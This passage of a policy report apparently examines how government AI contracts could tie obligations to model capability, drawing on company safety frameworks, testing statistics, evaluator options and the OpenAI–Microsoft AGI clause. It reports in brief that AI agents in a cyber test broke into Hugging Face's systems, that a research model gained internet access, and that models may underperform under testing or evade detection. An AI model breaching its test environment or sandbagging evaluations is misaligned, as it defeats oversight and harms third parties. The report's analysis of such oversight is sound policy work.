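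Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds "alert thresholds", which the company sets slightly below its actual thresholds so that it notices a model getting close before the next full assessment. A contract could likewise have two thresholds. The agency and the contractor would start talks when a model reached the lower one, and the rules would change when it reached the higher one.

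### The versions now in force

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | An unnamed "governance function" |
| What follows | Planned safeguards and a published risk analysis | Safeguards before release, and at Critical during development too | Safeguards and a safety case before release |
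| Who can amend it | The board | OpenAI | Google, which reviews it at least once a year |

One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns AI that does AI research. A model crosses it if it could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, automated research is a plausible cause, and further acceleration looks likely. Once either happens, Anthropic plans, among other measures, to log all its critical development work and have an outside expert review its published Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the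 Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity covers a model that can build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against many well-protected critical systems without human guidance. A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), the company reserved the right to change its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised not to make such changes lightly.

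Google DeepMind's equivalent is vaguer. A model reaches the critical level for cyberattacks if it gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The company then prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an "appropriate governance function" has to accept it before release. The company doesn't say who performs that function. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the governance section thin and notes the reliance on internal judgment. It also welcomes the new "tracked" levels, which cover significant but less severe harm.

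METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds conditions for halting development in eight of 12 companies' policies. The eight include Anthropic's policy but not that of xAI, another Pentagon supplier. Most of Anthropic's commitments to delay now depend on its competitors. All 12 companies say how they will update their policies. If the Pentagon wrote "the contractor will follow its own safety framework" into each of its AI agreements, the level of protection would differ between vendors, and each vendor could change it by updating its framework.

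### How OpenAI handled its first Critical model

OpenAI first applied its top cybersecurity threshold in the summer of 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in its unreleased model Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated September 1, confirms that the model had crossed the threshold. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the host computer. The company trained it to refuse more harmful requests, added monitoring that can stop unauthorized activity, and initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It released Astra broadly on September 3, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview*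 (2026), less than four weeks after the first warning.

Much of this is what an agency would want from a contract. The company found a new ability before release, told the public within a day, delayed parts of the work and restricted the dangerous function while releasing the rest. It also published evidence that the safeguards had improved. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

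But OpenAI made every decision itself, including some that another party might have disputed. Under the framework, if a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused only some frontier training, for two weeks, after AI agents running a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then continued smaller work under stricter controls, and on August 28 it restarted a large training run it had held back longer.

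Whether this counts as halting depends on when the duty began and what counts as having specified a Critical standard. The duty may have begun on August 7, when the company couldn't rule the ability out, or some weeks later, when it confirmed the ability. OpenAI could reasonably say that its new security requirements met the condition of specifying a standard before the large run restarted, but a customer with a contractual right to the halt could reasonably ask to see that standard. Whether the 91.5% refusal rate is sufficient is also a matter of judgment, because the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

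### What the companies changed in 2026

Anthropic changed its policy the most. Earlier versions committed the company not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, announced on February 24 (Anthropic, 2026), separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations alone.

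Anthropic's stated reason is that the overall danger depends on every developer, and that if a careful company paused while the others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead and no competitor will soon catch up, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that capability level has strong safety measures. It has also said that it remains free to pause at any other time.

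GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company wouldn't follow in practice, but raises the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic insider, points out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, even if readers had the impression that it had bound itself. This last point matters most to a buyer, because customers who had relied on the old commitment had no say in whether it continued.

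Anthropic has also reworded the AI research threshold twice since February. In April it clarified that a doubling in the pace of progress referred to AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that steady progress doesn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". These changes may be fair clarifications, but a contract tied to whatever wording was current would have had three different triggers in under five months. The July change also makes the threshold harder to reach than some readers had assumed.

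OpenAI's changes came mostly through announcements rather than a new edition of its framework. In August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face incident and Astra's test results as reasons for slowing down. On September 28, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI described a full safety case as an "aspirational north star" for this documentation and was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

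According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release to customers. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that training takes place offline and that a research job's output must stop within 35 seconds of an order.

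These are more specific than most of the 2025 framework. A contracting officer could check a term like "within 35 seconds". But a contract that adopted the Preparedness Framework by name would include them only if it also cited the later announcements, and a company can drop a practice described in a blog post more easily than one in a formal policy.

### Can a contract adopt a framework by reference?

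A contract can make an outside document binding by citing it, as OpenAI's Pentagon agreement already does with the January 2023 version of the directive on autonomous weapons. An agency could cite a safety framework in the same way. The contract should identify the version and sections that apply and require the contractor to follow them. If it only describes the framework as background, the contractor can argue that it never agreed to follow it.

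The harder choice is between the version in force at signing and whichever version is current.

#### The fixed version

Suppose the agency in the running example had signed its three-year document-reading contract in January 2026, with Anthropic as the developer. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, was then in force and still tied deployment to specific safeguards. If the contract had adopted that version, the commitment would have continued to apply under the contract after Anthropic dropped it seven weeks later.

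The agency might not have been able to use the old version of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic's staff now assess models against different thresholds and publish Risk Reports, which the old version doesn't mention. The contract would therefore depend on a finding that nobody was producing. And because the agency's contract is with the integrator, the integrator would be promising that Anthropic will follow a policy Anthropic has withdrawn. An integrator that understood this would refuse, or charge for the risk.

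A contract that fixes one version of a framework can also preserve a weaker rule. Google DeepMind's April 2026 edition introduced its tracked levels and raised the recommended security for models that reach its critical levels in weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. An agency that had adopted the previous version would have missed both improvements.

#### The current version

Adopting "the framework as amended from time to time" solves those problems but creates a worse one, because the developer could then change the contract's terms without the agency's agreement. The standard commercial clause requires both parties to agree to changes in writing. The agency would give up that protection in advance for the terms that matter most when a model becomes dangerous.

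Anthropic put five versions of its safety framework into effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026. It promises to publish each new version "prior to or on its effective date", so if a contract relied on the framework's thresholds, Anthropic could change the test for a new model without advance notice. GSA's clause, by contrast, aims to give agencies at least 30 days to evaluate a major new model.

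Most of the later changes did not weaken the policy. One let the Long-Term Benefit Trust ask for outside review of a Risk Report, and another required the company to disclose when it had left something out of the public version. An agency could do well under a vendor's current policy while their interests align, but the contract is meant to protect the agency when those interests differ.

#### Copying the words

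Most agencies would do better to copy the one threshold they need into the contract itself. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity if it can automate "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". An agency worried about an AI system attacking its network could put those words in its schedule of services, which takes precedence over the other parts of a commercial contract. The definition would then change only if both sides agreed, even if OpenAI revised its framework. The agency could also apply it to other developers' models, including open-weight models such as GLM 5.3.

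The agency could still use the developer's own findings as an early warning. For example, a clause could require the contractor to tell the contracting officer within five days of learning that the developer had placed a model at High or Critical. A developer could avoid making that finding by renaming or abolishing the level, so the clause could also require notice of either change. Even a small integrator could comply, because it would only have to read the developer's announcements.

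Turning voluntary policies into contract terms would probably lead companies to admit less and promise less. Anthropic (2026) has published a list of its own lapses in its policy's first year. For example, it completed one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. The company judged the risk to be minimal and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. Under a contract, the three-day delay could have been a breach, and if the company had certified that it was in compliance, a whistleblower might have tried to bring a False Claims Act case. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early critique, complains that OpenAI's policy "isn't much of a commitment" because it rarely specifies how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. Lawyers reviewing the policy as a contract term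 would probably make it even vaguer.

### Harms that the frameworks leave out

The companies wrote these policies for disasters. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Its Frontier Governance Framework uses a lower threshold, drawn from legislation, of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. Losing the entire value of the agency's $3 million document-reading contract would amount to 0.3% of that dollar threshold.

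The successor model's ability to close complaints would fail three of the five conditions that OpenAI sets for tracking an ability. The harm is plausible and testers could measure it, but it isn't severe in OpenAI's sense. It also isn't new, because ordinary software could have closed complaints automatically in 2021, and it isn't irreversible, because staff can reopen a complaint once they notice the mistake. OpenAI is right to leave this ability out of a policy about catastrophes, but its absence doesn't mean the agency has nothing to worry about.

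OpenAI's tiers for "loss of control" come closer. At the lowest tier, a model can "reliably complete complex, multi-step tasks" but falls short of human experts. At the next, it works at about an expert's level and can reliably avoid detection by various kinds of tests. An agency could borrow the part about multi-step tasks as a rough description of when a model has become more than a document reader. It would have to drop the part about evading detection, because a model can close the wrong complaint without hiding anything. OpenAI warns that these tiers are exploratory and may change substantially.

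The frameworks leave out reliability because safety teams are reassured when a model is bad at designing weapons, while buyers need a model that is good at tasks such as reading files. A document reader that misread a third of its files would not trigger any of these thresholds. The thresholds also give no reason to let analysts check fewer summaries, because the frameworks only add safeguards as a model improves.

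The same goes for the uses that divided Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic says its scaling policy covers catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to its usage policy, where its surveillance rules belong. The scaling policy mentions weapons development but not whether a model should choose targets. Google DeepMind's framework has thresholds for helping with cyberattacks and for manipulating people's beliefs, but none for compiling a profile of a citizen from lawful records. An agency that adopted either framework in full would still have to negotiate the questions that ended the Pentagon's relationship with Anthropic.

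The companies' frameworks only partly cover decisions delegated to AI. Anthropic has a threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a global catastrophe. The company expects this to apply first inside AI companies and says it may later apply to systems "deployed within government". A benefits agency that let a model decide claims would be relying on it heavily, but wrongly refusing ten thousand people, though a scandal, would not be the kind of global catastrophe the threshold covers.

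### Government customers and internal use

These documents describe government mainly as an authority that the companies inform or consult. Google DeepMind aims to share information with "appropriate government authorities" if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. It could do so by telling a national security office without telling the agency that uses the model. OpenAI would consult the US government about nuclear risks, which it says nobody can fully study outside a classified setting.

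It is also unclear whether the policies cover a model that a company makes only for the government. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover "publicly deployed" models, and models that the company uses internally if they pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. A custom model such as Claude Gov, running on a classified network, doesn't clearly fit either group. Google defines external deployment more broadly, to include any release outside the company. But Google can skip the full capability assessment for a small, private release that it judges to be low-risk, and a pilot with one office of an agency might qualify. A contract can settle both points in a sentence by stating that the developer will assess the version it supplies to the agency.

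"Internal" in these documents means use by the developer's own staff. This matters to a customer because the developer often has a successor model before its customers do. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analyzed. This could give an agency weeks of warning. OpenAI requires protection against misaligned behavior before large-scale internal use of a model it rates High in cybersecurity. Google requires its misuse safeguards only for external releases, but applies its rules on automated research and misalignment to high-risk internal uses as well.

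Many of the safeguards also depend on the developer running the model. Google's list includes monitoring, account moderation and checking who the users are. If an agency keeps its own copy of the model on government servers, as Memorandum 11 may lead it to do, Google could do little of this without the agency's cooperation. The agency could still adopt the framework's threshold, but it would have to supply these safeguards itself.

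If the developer does run the model, its safeguards can interrupt the agency's work. OpenAI warned that Astra's monitoring might stop legitimate tasks, including some that seem unrelated to cybersecurity. A person using ChatGPT may be able to review the action and continue, but if software connects to Astra directly, as an integrator's document reader normally would, the task stops. An agency that adopts OpenAI's threshold therefore needs to decide whether to accept these stoppages too, and what its analysts will do during them.

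Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind proposes in its framework to write the thresholds into customers' contracts. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with its Responsible Scaling Policy. In practice, the policy therefore limits the contract to some extent, whereas a buyer would want the contract to limit the policy. The officer could object if an agency asked for a term that conflicted with the policy, but the agency has no matching right when Anthropic changes the policy.

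A standard shared by several companies would suit a contract better, because no single vendor could rewrite it. Anthropic itself thinks third parties should eventually judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. OpenAI's proposed common limits could become such a standard, but the company hasn't yet set an exact threshold or said how a developer would pass the first check, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

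## What evidence could trigger a clause, and who would judge it?

For the document reader, the most useful evidence would come from testing the successor on a copy of the agency's case system. A published benchmark score costs less to obtain but is weaker evidence of whether the model will close a complaint. Every test has a margin of error, so the parties need to agree in advance how to treat a close result. They also need to agree in advance who makes the finding. The vendor and the agency are the easiest judges to arrange, but each may have a stake in the answer.

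### Seven kinds of evidence

The table rates seven possible triggers for a contract like the document reader's.

| Trigger | Relevance | Cost | Repeatability | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Depends on how closely the tasks match the work | Low for a public test | High if the settings stay the same | Low if the tasks are public |
| Length of task | Moderate | High, because skilled people must do the tasks too | Moderate | Moderate |
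| Dangerous-capability test | High, for that danger only | High | Moderate, since it depends on the testers' skill | Low if the vendor tests alone |
| Training compute | Low | Low | High | Moderate, since the developer supplies the figure |
| New tool or permission | High for actions, low for skills | Very low | High | High if the agency controls the settings |
| Incident | High, but late | Low, apart from the harm | Low | Low if the vendor does the reporting |
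| Expert finding | High if the experts know the work | High | Low | Depends on who picks the experts |

A benchmark score is easy to obtain because the developer has often published it before the contractor offers the model. But a developer can raise its score by training on tasks like the ones in a public test, which is harder to do when the tasks are private. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, announced a platform that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). An agency could do something similar on a small scale by building tasks from complaints its staff have already resolved.

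The length of task a model can complete is more relevant to supervision, because if a model can work alone for a day, an official who checks once a week may find mistakes too late. But a model fails half the tasks at the length METR reports for it. METR also uses mainly software tasks, and a model can be good at those and poor at benefits claims. A threshold based on task length would also go out of date quickly, since at the pace METR estimates, models would reach a limit of eight times the current length in about 13 months.

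In a dangerous-capability test, evaluators try to get the model to do one harmful thing, such as break into a protected computer. A success is strong evidence that the model has the capability, but a failure may only mean that the evaluators used the wrong prompt. When GLM 5.3 broke into Firefox but not Chrome, its testers could not rule out that a different prompt would have worked on Chrome.

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. The figure exists before anyone tests the model, and it doesn't change with the prompt. Microsoft (2025) disclosed that its revised agreement with OpenAI included compute thresholds. They applied if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, before OpenAI declared that AGI existed. The companies gave no number, but said the thresholds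 were significantly larger than the systems used to train leading models at the time.

Training compute is a poor guide to the document reader's capabilities because it stays the same whether or not the integrator connects the model to the case system. Developers also learn to train equally capable models with less compute, and an agency would usually have to take the developer's word for the amount used.

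A new tool or permission is the easiest trigger to check. The successor can close complaints only if someone gives it an account on the case system and a way to change records. A clause could take effect, without any measurement, whenever anyone gives the model the power to change something outside the document system. This trigger would miss a model that becomes better at using the permissions it already has. If the old model could run code but wasn't good enough to attack the agency's network, a better one might be able to do so with the same access.

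An incident is real evidence from the agency's own work, but it comes after the harm. Incidents are also a poor guide to how often a problem occurs, because the number recorded depends on how they are found and reported. An agency that reads its logs every day will find more wrongly closed complaints than one that waits for the public to object, and a contractor may report fewer incidents if reporting them costs it money. An incident is therefore better as a reason to stop and test the model than as the only trigger.

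Experts can weigh evidence that doesn't fit into one score, and they can recognize an ability nobody thought to test for. But two groups of experts may disagree about the same model, and the losing side can blame the choice of experts.

A contract can combine these options. For the document reader, a new model or permission could start a test on the copied case system, and the result would determine whether the rules changed. An incident could start the same test outside the normal schedule, and an expert could settle a disputed result.

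### What a score of 53% means

Suppose the agency uses the illustrative threshold from the start of the contract, under which new rules apply to a model that completes at least half of a set of office tasks without help. The agency tests the successor model on 200 independent tasks, and the model completes 106 (53%).

Those 200 tasks are a sample of the work the agency might give the model, and a different 200 would produce a somewhat different score. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate and n is the number of tasks. For a 50% success rate on 200 tasks, it is √(0.25/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, or 7 points.

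A score of 53% doesn't show which side of the threshold the model is on, because its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 60%. A model with a true rate of exactly 50% would score 53% or more in about 22% of such tests.

Adding tasks would shrink the margin of error slowly. The agency would need 800 tasks to cut it in half, and about 1,070 to get it down to 3 points. The tasks also have to be independent. If the agency wrote five variations on each of 40 complaints, a model that could handle one variation would probably handle all five. If all five always gave the same result, the test would be only as informative as one with 40 tasks, and its margin would be about 15 points.

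#### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

The parties could make the measured score the trigger. The 106 completed tasks would then count as crossing the threshold, whatever the model's true rate. This rule is simple to apply, but it gives the side that dislikes the result a reason to ask for another test.

Retesting can change the outcome even if the model stays the same. A model with a true success rate of 53% has about an 18% chance of scoring below half on a single test of 200 tasks. If the contractor could run five tests with fresh tasks and submit the lowest score, the chance would rise to about 63%. The contract should fix the number of tests in advance or combine the results of every test.

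Another approach is to decide which side bears the uncertainty. If crossing the threshold adds a restriction, the agency could apply it to any model that scores above 43%, because such a model might really be able to do half the tasks. If crossing the threshold removes a restriction, the agency could require a score of at least 57%. Contractors may think this unfair, but they can account for the rule in their prices if they know about it before bidding.

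Detecting rare mistakes takes much larger tests. Suppose the agency gives the successor 200 files to summarize, and it closes no complaints by mistake. The true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. In an office that handles 50,000 complaints a year, that rate would mean about 750 wrongly closed cases.

### Ten tests and one false alarm

An agency might want to test for ten abilities instead of one. Suppose each test gives a false alarm for 5% of models that lack the ability it tests for. If the tests are independent, a model that lacks all ten abilities has about a 40% chance of triggering at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95^10).

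The problem gets worse over the life of a contract. If the agency ran the ten tests on eight successive models, all of them harmless, it would have about a 98% chance of at least one false alarm. Real tests often share tools and methods, so their errors may occur together, which would make the true figure lower. Even so, the risk of false alarms is another reason to write only one or two such clauses.

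The agency could make each test stricter. Cutting the false-alarm rate to about 0.5% per test would lower the chance of at least one false alarm across all ten tests to about 5%, but stricter tests also miss more real abilities.

A second, independent test after each alarm would also reduce false alarms. The chance of two in a row would be only 0.25% per ability, or about 2.5% across all ten. But if each test detected a real ability nine times out of ten, requiring both would catch it only 81% of the time. When the ability is dangerous, the agency could restrict it after the first alarm and lift the restriction if the second test found nothing.

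### Why one model can have several scores

The result depends on how evaluators set up the test as well as on chance, and adding more tasks doesn't remove the differences caused by setup.

A model's test score can depend heavily on how many attempts it gets. If a model has a 30% chance of completing each task on one try, it will complete about 83% of them at least once in five independent tries. An attacker needs only one success, so the 83% is the better figure for an agency worried about attacks. An agency that wants reliable office work is better served by the 30%, because analysts won't run every file five times and look for the right answer.

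Prompts and tools have similar effects. A model may fail to fill out a form because it can't see the screen clearly, then succeed when given a text version of the page. A longer time limit can let it notice and correct a mistake. Safeguards can also lower scores, as the new classifier probably did when Claude Fable 5 returned. Models may also perform below their real ability when someone is testing them.

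A contract therefore has to specify the pass mark and the test settings, including at least the model version, instructions, tools, number of attempts, time limit and safeguards. To compare two models, the agency should keep the other settings the same. To find out the worst that a model could do, it should let skilled evaluators change the prompts and tools until they get the strongest result they can.

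#### Tests that become too easy

A benchmark saturates when the best models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. Errors in the scoring key can cap scores below 100%. If the key has wrong answers for 5% of the tasks, a perfect model will score about 95% and never trigger a clause with a 97% threshold. Saturation also makes small differences look more important than they are. On a 200-task test, the difference between 98% and 99% is two tasks.

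The parties could agree at signing to replace the test when a model scores above, say, 90%. The evaluator would run both tests on several models and set a new threshold about as hard to reach as the old one. If the old threshold was 50%, and models that scored 50% on the old test scored around 35% on the new one, the new threshold would be 35%. Without this procedure, the agency would have to negotiate a new test just when the model had become much more capable.

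#### Testing the system that analysts use

For most supervision rules, an agency with GSA's clause in its contract should use its right to test the deployed system rather than rely on the developer's scores.

Even then, a small difference between the test setup and the real one can hide the ability that matters. If the integrator tests the successor on a copy of the case system that has no button for closing complaints, the test can't show whether the successor would close them. The copy needs the same functions as the real system, with invented or old records in place of live ones. Evaluators should also check those records for changes after each task, because a good summary doesn't show whether the model did anything else.

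A test result applies only to the configuration the agency tested. If the integrator later gives the model access to e-mail, the agency can't tell from the old result how the model will use it. The contractor should keep a record of the tested configuration and report changes to the agency so it can decide whether to test again.

### Four possible judges

A vendor can test a model before anyone else sees it and has access to details that outsiders lack. Company safety frameworks rely on this kind of testing by the developer. The direction of the vendor's bias depends on the consequences of the finding. The document reader's developer would have reason to play down the model's ability to control a computer if that finding kept part of its product switched off, and to exaggerate the ability if crossing a threshold earned it a higher price.

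The buying agency knows its own work best, and it can see whether a model has closed a complaint without needing classified information. Cyberattacks are harder to judge. Tillipman (2026) argues in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that agency purchasing teams generally can't assess a leading model's cyber abilities from scratch, because they typically lack the expertise, the test environments and the access to classified information about threats. She is probably right. Even when judging its own work, the agency isn't neutral. A manager may accept the model too quickly to clear a backlog, or find fault too quickly to get a price cut.

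An independent body has less to gain from the result, as long as neither side controls its funding. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research and development centers, which do research under long-term government contracts. Its examples include MITRE's national security center and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centers already have secure buildings and technical staff. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers.

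But these centers depend on government money. If the Pentagon used one to judge a dispute over a Pentagon contract, the contractor could reasonably object that its customer was paying the judge. An outside assessment also takes time, and an agency that has already lost its old model may not have much.

A public authority can make one finding that applies to many contracts, so agencies don't have to repeat expensive tests and contractors don't have to negotiate a different threshold with every customer. But a mistake would affect all those contracts at once. The authority would usually judge the model in general rather than the version connected to one agency's records, so its finding would be most useful for dangers that many agencies share.

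#### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The obvious civilian authority to judge the evidence is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within NIST that tests frontier models for the US government. Since 2024, CAISI and its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, have had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to evaluate models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI had also signed agreements by May 2026. CAISI reported completing more than 40 assessments, some of unreleased models.

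In March 2026, CAISI also agreed to support evaluations for USAi, a GSA platform that agencies use to test and adopt AI. A contract for the document reader could use a CAISI finding about dangerous abilities and leave the agency to test how the model handles complaints.

CAISI could not easily take on this role today. Tillipman says it lacks the resources and statutory backing it would need. She also cites a Wall Street Journal report, published a week after Trump signed the June executive order, that administration officials had told CAISI to stop reporting publicly on its assessments while they carried out the order, though testing continued internally. An agency could still use unpublished results if CAISI shared them, but a contractor would have trouble challenging a finding it couldn't read.

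### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump's order gave the most important new role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government systems. Klare connects the order to concern about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that was very good at finding flaws in software. Other companies had similar abilities or were likely to soon.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber abilities. The process sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The text could mean only that the director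 sets the threshold, but Tillipman and the Federation of American Scientists both read it as also letting the director decide which models have crossed it.

The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model they are building qualifies. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. They can also work with the government to choose those partners, whose early access is meant to improve the security of critical infrastructure.

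An earlier draft had a 90-day access period. Tillipman recounts that the White House canceled a signing ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after calls from technology leaders, and that Trump signed the shorter version twelve days later. The final text disclaims any mandatory licensing or permission requirement for new models.

The government's purchasing power may make the framework less voluntary in practice. An agency could require vendors to take part, or give a higher rating to those that do. Tillipman expects either policy to influence developers that want federal business. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

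#### Could a contract use the designation?

A capability-contingent clause could take effect when the NSA designates a model as covered. For example, the clause could keep a covered model off an agency's internal network until the contracting officer approved the connection. The agency wouldn't need its own cyber laboratory, and the contractor couldn't influence the result by choosing a favorable test.

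The designation would still be an awkward trigger. It covers only cyber abilities, so it wouldn't identify a harmless-looking document reader that closes complaints. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order doesn't require them to tell an integrator or the agency buying the model. A contract would have to specify who must give notice, and the clause should take effect when that notice arrives.

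The threshold is also secret and may change. If the NSA lowered it, a clause could take effect even though the model had not changed. The developer might not learn why, and the order gives it no right to challenge the decision in court. Tillipman says that an ordinary procurement challenge might cover a contract's visible terms but not the classified test behind them.

Little of the process became public over the summer. The White House finalized the voluntary framework in August but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reported that the NSA had a key role in the testing program but its deputy director didn't say which companies were taking part.

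Tillipman accepts that developers would quickly game a test if the government published its prompts, attack methods and detailed scoring rules, but she objects to also keeping the standard and the reasons for a designation secret. The Federation of American Scientists adds that nobody outside the NSA can catch the agency's errors, because the same official sets and applies the standard.

Tillipman proposes that CAISI publish a common testing method and that accredited outside assessors run the tests. The NSA would supply classified details about threats in a confidential annex. The Federation of American Scientists would leave the final decision with federal agencies but assign the technical assessment to the federally funded centers. Either arrangement would suit a contract better than the current one, because a contractor could learn the standard its model had to meet without seeing the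 test questions.

The NSA is also part of the Defense Department, so in a Pentagon contract the judge would work for the same department as the buyer. That may be acceptable when the question is whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, a subject the NSA knows well. It would be harder to accept if the finding also lowered the Pentagon's price.

### The OpenAI–Microsoft AGI clause

The best-known term of this kind was in a contract between two companies, Microsoft and OpenAI. Until 2026, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had created AGI. The companies have not published the full contract, so most of what outsiders know comes from announcements, court filings and press reports.

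Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI when their partnership began in July 2019. OpenAI announced at the time that it planned to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Before the companies revised the terms in 2025, OpenAI's board could have cut Microsoft off from future models by declaring AGI, according to GeekWire. The Information reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this in 2019, when industry insiders regarded AGI as a fantasy.

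#### Defining AGI

OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That may be good enough for a mission statement, but in a contract it leaves a lot to argue about. The parties would have to decide which work counts, which humans to compare the system with, and whether "most" refers to the number of jobs or their value. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, also says that a contract needs a more concrete definition.

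OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly tried a financial definition of AGI in 2023. According to a December 2024 press report quoted by Willison, AGI would exist only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Those profits came to about $100 billion.

A dollar figure is more concrete, but it isn't a good measure of ability, because profits also depend on how many customers a model has and how good its competitors are. An ordinary model might therefore qualify when a much more capable one doesn't. The definition also reportedly concerned the ability to generate the profits, not profits already earned, so someone would still have had to forecast them.

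#### Why the companies added a panel

Before October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025). This may have given it leverage over Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion in the company. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would point to a high-performing model and declare AGI too early.

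Microsoft had leverage of its own in 2025. GeekWire reports that OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. A large financing led by SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the change by the end of the year. The companies announced their new agreement on October 28, after nearly a year of negotiations. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would now have to verify the declaration.

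The agreement also made the declaration less important, because Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. The table compares the published terms with those the companies announced six months later.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's license for models and products | Through 2032, even after AGI | Through 2032 |
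| Exclusive rights | Until AGI | License no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Until the panel verified AGI, or through 2030 if that came first | Not mentioned |
| Revenue-share payments from OpenAI | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, with a total cap |

Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted in October that it was unclear how the panel would work or what definition it would use. The Decoder points out that OpenAI's Sam Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August. He and Jakub Pachocki also wanted to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and said they would define what that meant when the time came. A company can put off defining a research goal, but doing so with a term in a contract would invite a dispute.

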